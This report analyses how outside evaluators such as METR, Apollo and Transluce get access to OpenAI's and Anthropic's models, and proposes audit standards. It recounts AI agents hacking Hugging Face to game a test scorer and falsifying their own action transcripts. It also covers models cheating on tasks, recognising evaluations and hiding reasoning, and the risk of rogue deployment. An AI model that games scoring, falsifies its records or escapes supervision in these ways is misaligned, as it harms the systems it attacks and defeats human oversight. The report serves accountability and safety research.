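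**Transluce**, a nonprofit, will have staff on site at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will review how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what the designers wanted), rather than search for misbehaviour from scratch. They will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and can read their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. They can also review selected evaluations, many transcripts from past training and testing, and documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments. They can run some of their own tests on the available models.

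Six weeks is short for this much material, particularly over the end-of-year holidays. Transluce calls the pilot a first step. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details.

OpenAI says it intends to conduct two assessments with METR. One would look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR would be able to sample checkpoints and examine records of training, evaluations and misalignment monitoring. Within the selected run and the agreed access, it would set its own priorities and adjust its searches and experiments as it learned more. This freedom is valuable because an evaluator looking for unknown failures cannot specify in advance where to look. The other assessment would test OpenAI's monitoring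 system, and the parties have agreed to it only provisionally.

Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training. OpenAI names its own researchers as the main audience, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but the description fits, because helping engineers fix a training run is a different job from telling the public whether the company's claims are true.

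### Security, staff screening and disputes

Both developers control the equipment that evaluators use. Anthropic supplies METR's hardware, and OpenAI supplies Transluce with on-site devices, infrastructure and a temporary workspace. OpenAI must also approve individual Transluce staff in advance, and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems or conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, but the published terms do not mention an appeal process specifically for rejected candidates.

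The Indian Express reports that the parties discussed two stricter measures during the October negotiations: having the developer's employees observe embedded teams at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An observer would make theft harder, but would also learn which files interested the evaluator. A ban on simultaneous work would be awkward for METR, which now has arrangements with both companies. If the ban applied to individuals, METR could comply by keeping separate teams, as it already does at Anthropic.

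A cooling-off period would go further by preventing evaluators from moving to a rival for some time after they finish. Transluce's published terms do not include one, and the restriction reported from the negotiations covered only simultaneous work. Anthropic's exclusion of architectural information partly serves the same purpose, because evaluators who never see that information cannot take it to a rival.

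Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree about access, redactions or other conditions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the committee is part of OpenAI's governance. The published terms do not provide for an outside arbitrator.

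Transluce has another form of leverage because it will publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. A developer may hesitate to refuse a reasonable request if the refusal will be made public.

### Talking to OpenAI's staff

Conversations help evaluators find things they would not know to look for in a database. OpenAI's terms for Apollo restrict these conversations at two points.

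Apollo can speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, although Apollo may suggest candidates. The evaluators must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story. OpenAI would therefore know the person's identity before the evaluators heard the reason for the approach.

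Apollo also cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless it establishes the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo found the gap in the monitoring records, it could report it on that basis. Otherwise it would ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not publish what the engineer had said.

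Attestation guards against employees misremembering things or speaking loosely, and it gives the public a formal statement to hold the company to. However, it also lets the company decide whether an uncomfortable remark becomes usable evidence, and a developer could achieve the same accuracy by checking a draft for errors. Asking the company to attest to a remark might also reveal who made it, if only a few people knew the fact.

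### Can OpenAI suppress an unfavourable finding?

Press accounts have given different impressions of OpenAI's power over the reports. The terms that the evaluators themselves have described are more precise.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also withhold data from Apollo if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to conceal data merely because it might look bad. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, and its reports will identify questions it could not assess.

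Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI will see it before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could include almost anything Transluce finds on site. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

A separate clause bars Transluce from publishing any results, good or bad, about internal-only models. The clause doesn't single out criticism, but it could still keep serious findings from the public. If Transluce found signs of deception in a model like the one chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face incident, it could not tell the public. The Safety and Security Committee would still learn of the finding, because Transluce will give it the complete, unredacted report.

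OpenAI therefore has no right to delete a conclusion just because it dislikes it. It can still withhold a damaging fact from the public if the fact is confidential, concerns an internal-only model that Transluce examined, or rests on something an employee told Apollo that has not been confirmed. When OpenAI reads a draft, it has a lawsuit to consider as well as competitors. California sued the company in the same week that OpenAI announced the programme, ITPro reports, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

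### The main terms compared

The table compares METR's agreement with Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are best known. The announced terms of OpenAI's agreements with METR and Goodfire mostly describe the tasks each group will do.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Roughly equal to Anthropic's own risk teams, except for customer data, privileged communications and architecture | Information relevant to four agreed claims, for specific models and periods | A handful of models, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents; more on request if OpenAI agrees |
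| **Staff contact** | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Employees selected by OpenAI; others only after Apollo has brought in the company | No right to interview staff among the published terms |
| **Duration** | No fixed term reported | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| **Publication** | No veto over assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Two reports; staff remarks need attestation or independent proof | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models |
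| **Redaction** | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may say whether redactions were justified | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may disclose a meaningful effect on its conclusions |

The most important difference is that METR can generally see what Anthropic's risk teams see unless an exclusion applies, while Apollo and Transluce can see what OpenAI has agreed to show them. METR is therefore better placed to find a problem that nobody mentioned when the parties signed the contract. Anthropic's redaction terms also look tighter on paper, but the November assessment is a reason to wait for several more reports before assuming they will be tighter in practice.

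Anthropic has given one evaluator exceptional access and the rest much less, while OpenAI has given several evaluators moderate access for defined projects. The comparison would therefore look different if SecureBio were the example for Anthropic, because SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, whereas Apollo and Transluce control their own conclusions. OpenAI has also given specialists in deception access to training data and intermediate checkpoints, a substantial concession compared with earlier testing.

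### The promise of "employee-like access"

Many researchers concluded in November that OpenAI had not kept Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the internal Slack messages in which staff discuss their work. Von Arx compared this to being an employee who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

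The missing messages matter because formal documents usually record decisions after people have settled their disagreements. An evaluator reading only the final safety document might never learn that an engineer had objected to it.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of partners, but judged that they did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI linked the programme to the weaker White House pledge of late September and did not mention Altman's. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the stronger promise, but hoped the pilot would lead to it. Former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

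OpenAI did not directly answer the charge in its replies. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Spokesperson Gaby Raila noted that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and said OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can obtain statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally.

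The critics are right about the promise. Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and Apollo calls its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. Agreed standards are lacking, but that did not stop Anthropic from giving METR broader access a month earlier, and the evaluators' open letter had already proposed minimum conditions by then. OpenAI's better defence is that the pilots were short. Starting with narrow access and expanding it after a few months of careful handling would be a reasonable way to build trust, and the assessment planned with Transluce in 2027 will be an early test of whether access expands.

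### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, while the industry was still negotiating these terms, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

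The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI could have had a legitimate complaint even if every conversation with METR concerned safety, because an employee can disclose information the company was entitled to protect while discussing a proper subject. Korbak's account is also plausible, because evaluators often need the information that a developer considers sensitive, and employees who brief them must constantly judge what they can share.

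The effect on other employees depends less on which account is true than on what they believe. An engineer might think that OpenAI's monitoring misses a certain kind of behaviour. If that engineer is not on Apollo's approved list, the evaluators must involve the company before discussing the concern in any depth. The engineer would also know that three colleagues had recently lost their jobs in a dispute that, by one account, concerned contact with an evaluator. Many people would keep quiet, and Apollo could not tell how many concerns had gone unreported.

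OpenAI's process for confirming informal information addresses the accuracy of what staff say, but not the risk they take in saying it. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues makes it clearer to employees what they may share, though it gives them only permission to speak and no guarantee against punishment. A contract could provide that guarantee in writing and list the topics staff may discuss without asking. It could also allow the private interviews that METR proposed five days after the dismissals, so that the developer would not know which employee had raised a concern.

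## What evaluators have found under these agreements

Most of the published evidence about what bilateral access can reveal comes from METR. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it assessed four developers at once, reviewed a series of Anthropic's risk reports and investigated the Hugging Face incident. METR negotiated different terms for each project, and it has been unusually open about what those terms prevented it from doing.

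### One assessment of four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used inside their own companies from 16 February to 16 March 2026. It focuses on the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The developers also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was improving. METR also drew on its own tests, public documents, and a stress test of Anthropic's internal monitoring. This test and a similar one at OpenAI, both in 2026, found new vulnerabilities, according to *Updates*, METR's list of its publications.

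METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public details METR could publish. The companies received a draft of the final, public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

METR organised its evidence under means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards). It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring measures, but METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

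An outsider with a public model could have studied means, and perhaps motive. Opportunity depends on what a company monitors and which systems its agents can reach, so METR could hardly have assessed it without the companies' help. METR published its warning in May, before OpenAI's agents spent days in July coordinating an unauthorised attack. OpenAI's staff had launched those agents for a test, so the incident does not fully fit METR's definition, but it supports the concern about agents escaping supervision.

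### What METR conceded to the companies

METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave for any reason without the public learning that it had taken part.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. The report therefore omits some interesting supporting details without marking the omissions. METR states at the start of the report that, apart from the exceptions noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

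METR also depends on companies continuing to invite it in, and it acknowledged that this affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly to protect these relationships, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

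Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editorial judgement, but avoiding comparisons between companies withholds more from the public. Anyone who learns that rogue deployments were plausible at this group of companies will want to know whether one company was much worse at preventing them. One reader commented on METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

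### Halfway to a common standard

The pilot nevertheless removed much of the variation that makes bilateral agreements hard to compare. METR studied the same danger at all four companies during the same month, asked for the same kinds of evidence and applied the same reasoning to it. It also assessed companies instead of individual models and did not tie the work to product launches, so a developer could not limit the assessment to its safest product or postpone it by delaying a release.

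The pilot's common process did not amount to a common standard. METR set no pass mark, so a company could not fail. The pilot also set no minimum for what every company had to disclose, so two companies with the same weakness could have redacted different amounts of the evidence for it. Much of the method relied on METR's own judgement, so another evaluator could not simply apply it. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what both the assessor and the public should see.

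METR could compare the four companies, but it published its main conclusion about them as a group, so the public could make little use of the consistency.

### The first review of an Anthropic risk report

METR took on a more limited task when it began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic presented the argument and the evidence, and METR looked for weaknesses.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It examined nine routes to such a catastrophe, including poisoning the training data of future models and influencing decisions inside governments. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft, its own internal review and written answers to a checklist of assumptions.

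METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but found some of the reasoning overconfident. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so signs of a hidden motive would probably show up. METR replied that some misaligned reasoning might be simple enough for a model to do without writing it out. A model could learn in training to recognise a test or avoid mentioning a bad goal, without ever writing down a plan to do so.

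The checklist produced the clearest example of what access can achieve. METR had asked whether training put pressure on the models' chains of thought. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to omit them while still acting on them, which makes its written reasoning poor evidence of safety. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nobody could have found this error from the published text, and Anthropic had not found it before METR asked.

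The review led to other changes. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three and nine. These totals only roughly indicate how much Anthropic fixed, since some of the final issues were new. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also described redacted evidence about how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model.

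METR still had to trust Anthropic on several points. It could not directly verify the computing estimates. To check the company's checklist answers, METR had also planned to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had spoken to only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers.

### Private evidence about Opus 4.6

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted the main conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

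METR's main worry was evaluation awareness. Many of Anthropic's tests used artificial scenarios that the model might recognise, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how recognition affected behaviour. METR also pointed to actual misbehaviour. When it measured how long a task the models could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which its predecessor did, though its methods for the two were not identical. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that an evaluator working before release would not have.

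METR asked more than two dozen follow-up questions, and the answers eased some of its concerns and raised others. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for incentives to seek power, and METR at first considered the evidence from this scan significantly inadequate. METR reduced this to a minor objection after Anthropic privately shared further results and explained that people had checked the 4% of environments where the scan had failed.

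Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and it did better than earlier models. Anthropic privately told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at deception but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

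Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues in response. METR published reviews of both versions and recommended that readers use its review of the first, which preserves the objections that Anthropic later resolved. Without that review, the public would see a stronger report and could not tell how much of the improvement came from outside pressure.

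### A survey of sixteen employees

METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed a section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was therefore very low. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

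METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised the employee survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Respondents were also told that the survey would help to rule the capability in or out, and the question appeared in a table that referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

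Five of the 16 participants had originally given higher answers. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR thought that contacting only the employees with worrying answers could bias the result, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Anthropic later disclosed in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which meant the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

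METR had examined the same survey in March and written that all five had changed their answers. That external review therefore missed the mistake, which came to light only because METR later asked more questions about the subject.

METR also thought the argument left out the important possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research without automating all of it. For instance, people might still choose the direction while AI systems write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results.

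METR eventually agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey and anticipated the correction in an updated review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both the March review and this one, but it let METR publish a judgement that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

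### The August 2026 report

In its next risk report, covering February to July, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company kept its "low" rating for automated research, but with noticeably less confidence. It also disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in one of its misuse filters.

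METR published a review of the misalignment section on 20 October. On automated research, it went beyond reviewing an argument and spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It published those findings on 5 November. Anthropic had set a threshold of AI speeding up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, the company did not believe it had reached this threshold. It invited METR to examine that claim, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves).

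METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use, also with considerable uncertainty. It gave very little weight to informal Slack polls in which staff reported working up to 12 times faster, because people had put little effort into their answers and faster individuals do not necessarily make a faster company.

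Including newer, unreleased models in the same type of calculation raised the estimate from Anthropic's published figure of 1.7 times to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October. Outsiders could not have made this correction because they did not have access to the models' scores.

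Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is less certain. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the findings and Anthropic's policy and thought the company apparently had. Anthropic could still disagree based on the lower end of METR's range, and an estimate for October does not prove that the company was wrong in August.

Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence that outsiders cannot settle the question themselves. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. McCandlish also described METR's work as separate from the embedded evaluators announced in October. The newer terms for those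 evaluators therefore probably did not apply, and the heavy redaction is weak evidence of how those terms will work.

### Outside investigators at OpenAI

Investigators had to reconstruct the Hugging Face incident after it happened. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR identifies as Redwood Research's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

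METR and OpenAI agreed before the work began on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, and whether the agents had collaborated or concealed their actions. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also considered whether the test itself had contributed to the events. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms.

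The investigators published 91 pages on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the investigators' work informed its analysis. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

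Evaluators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of these agents had been trying to solve hacking problems that were accidentally impossible, and had started looking for ways to cheat.

The agents' reasoning suggested that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They had already worked out how to generate the codes that would prove a successful hack, but they mistakenly believed that the scorer would reject a code obtained in the wrong way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had described the goal of the attack as stealing the test's solutions. Locking away those solutions would not have removed the agents' main motive.

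The investigators also found that some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions, so that a transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained these falsifications, all apparently small experiments. The investigators also searched for agents that had tried to alert a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

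### Getting hold of the full record

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more during the visit. To check how complete this collection was, they later took a random sample of messages and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. The sample contained 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, of which they could trace only three.

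OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators estimated that the final collection contained a little over 90% of the activity on the main board.

The extra visits changed the findings considerably. For example, the investigators didn't learn until the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying their transcripts. After the first visit, the investigators had offered to publish with the incomplete data and a clear warning. OpenAI accepted, saying that the full record would take substantially longer to assemble, but to its credit it supplied a nearly complete set in mid-August. Without the third visit, the published report would have been honest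 but would have missed one of the most important facts about the incident.

### Using AI agents to read the evidence

Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). Three people could not read more than a thousand of them in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check.

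The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

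GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed one. They thought they could not have done the work in the time available without AI help. A model from another company would have been less connected to the incident, but using one would presumably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor.

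### Questions the investigation left open

The investigators lacked the evidence to answer some questions. They could not explain why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or rule out that some agents had tampered with records without leaving a trace. They also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it after the incident.

The investigators' agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies. The period they examined ended on 13 July, although agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after that date. OpenAI also redacted some information about how it had trained and used the main model, and limited direct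 quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private report.

The public report described in detail what the agents did during one week, but it gave little independent evidence about why OpenAI had trained a model that behaved this way or whether its fixes would work. OpenAI could redact the report and refuse access next time, and the investigators acknowledged that this leverage had affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. Still, a reader of the version that METR posted on the forum LessWrong went too far in arguing that the report could not be called independent in any sense. The published findings embarrassed OpenAI, and the investigators stood by them.

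### Candour and the cases nobody sees

These projects show that developers will sometimes accept public criticism they could have prevented, and that an evaluator can reveal a good deal about its own compromises. METR volunteered that it had avoided comparisons and accepted some redactions, and critics have relied on those admissions ever since.

METR's reviews of Anthropic are harder to interpret. In October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, METR accepted the company's overall conclusion about risk each time, even when it severely criticised the evidence. Anthropic may have been right. It could also correct its reports before METR finished, which is one of the benefits of a review. But a developer is more likely to invite an evaluator when it expects to do well, and the public record is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

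Silent withdrawal makes the problem worse. Suppose evaluators assess ten companies and reach unfavourable conclusions about four. If two of those four withdraw without notice, the public sees eight reports, two of them unfavourable. The apparent failure rate falls from 40% to 25%, even though every published report is accurate. Readers could not correct for this because they would not know two reports were missing.

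The four companies in METR's pilot all appear to have stayed until the end. The published summary does not state whether METR approached other developers, or whether any refused or left partway through. Drawing conclusions about a particular company from its absence would be unfair, because METR may never have invited it.

Anthropic handled this better in the March and May 2026 reviews. The company could veto publication, but it allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have asked why if a review had not been published.

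Tougher evaluators could also see fewer cases. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR was conscious that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. Such a developer could investigate privately without having to suppress anything, and evaluators would have no redactions or refusals to disclose.

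## Common standards for access, evidence and reporting

METR could compare four developers in early 2026 because it had asked each of them for the same kinds of evidence. Most published results are harder to compare. In spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released model reports with some of the industry's most detailed accounts of tests for chemical and biological misuse. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that each included useful details that the others left out. If, for example, only one developer reports how many attempts its model had at each question, readers cannot tell whether a higher score reflects more knowledge or more attempts.

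*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed the reporting standard used in the comparison. The standard covers what an evaluation tests, how evaluators conduct it and how the results inform decisions. Staff of METR and SecureBio co-wrote the paper. Such a standard helps readers, but outside evaluators also need to know what they may examine and which findings would count against the developer.

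### What a shared protocol has to fix

The developer and the evaluator first have to agree on the claim under test. In May 2026, OpenAI recommended that evaluation reports state which claim the set-up was meant to test. Current models use tools and work through many steps, so the software around a model, which OpenAI calls the harness, can change the result considerably. If one evaluator tests a model's hacking ability with a code interpreter and another tests it without one, they could reach opposite conclusions that are each correct for the set-up used.

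The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being checked. An evaluator may need little more than the public product to check that it refuses dangerous requests, but needs records from training to check that training did not reward deception. Apollo Research calls the second kind of check a training-run assessment, which can cover intermediate checkpoints, training environments, reward signals, training datasets and the developer's response to warning signs.

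A protocol should also specify in advance what evidence would refute the claim. When Anthropic surveyed 16 employees, five gave worrying answers, and the company followed up with them. If it had committed beforehand to treating three such answers as evidence against its claim, the follow-up could not have changed the result so easily.

Evaluators also need suitable qualifications. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends matching expertise to the risk, with a cybersecurity specialist for cyber risks and a biologist for biological ones, and says assessors must be able to handle the statistics. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for particular specialties. Without such a programme, readers have to judge an evaluator mostly by its past work.

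Finally, the published opinions need a common form. Brundage and colleagues would have every report set out its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Each finding would also list its assumptions and lapse automatically if one stopped being true, for example because the developer had given the model a new tool. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes reporting principles for developers, governments and independent researchers. Governments have not settled how strict a template should be, and meeting notes published by AISI, the UK institute, list this as an open question because evaluations vary so much.

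### The AI Assurance Levels

The most ambitious of the main drafts grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a nonprofit think tank that aims to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". He previously led policy research at OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, and none lists a frontier developer as their employer. Evaluators would gain work if developers adopted the scheme, which gives the co-authors who work for them an interest in recommending deeper audits.

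The levels use three terms for access to a model. Black-box access lets an evaluator send queries and read the output. Grey-box access also reveals some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the whole model and usually retrain it.

| Level | Scope and duration | Typical access | What could still escape the auditor |
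|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | One system; a few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; chains of thought; some internal documents; key staff | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | One or more systems and wider company practices; months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; computing records; full safety arguments; staff from several departments | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
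| **AAL-3, high** | The whole company; several years | White-box access to all models; training data; relevant internal messages; authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| **AAL-4, very high** | The whole company, including its hardware; continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of |

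The levels differ most in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on the company's formal statements. At AAL-2, they draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gather themselves, for example by repeating a sample of the company's tests and checking that the model they examined is the one in use. They still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit should detect most concealment. An AAL-4 audit should hold up against a well-funded company determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an agreement between the United States and China might require AAL-4.

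A high assurance level does not mean that a developer is safe, because an auditor could establish with high assurance that the developer's safeguards were very poor.

In January 2026, the paper recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It described AAL-3 as potentially feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with significant investment. Its very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and possibly several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. These sums are small for a frontier developer, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

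The higher levels also guard against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from an accurate assessment of one part. An auditor might clear the flagship product while a riskier internal model goes untested, or test components separately and miss what they do in combination. The Hugging Face incident, six months after the paper appeared, involved both an internal-only model and agents acting in combination, which even a flawless AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's public product would not have examined.

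### What "appropriate" access means in the EU Code

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they will comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it. Under the Code, "appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes".

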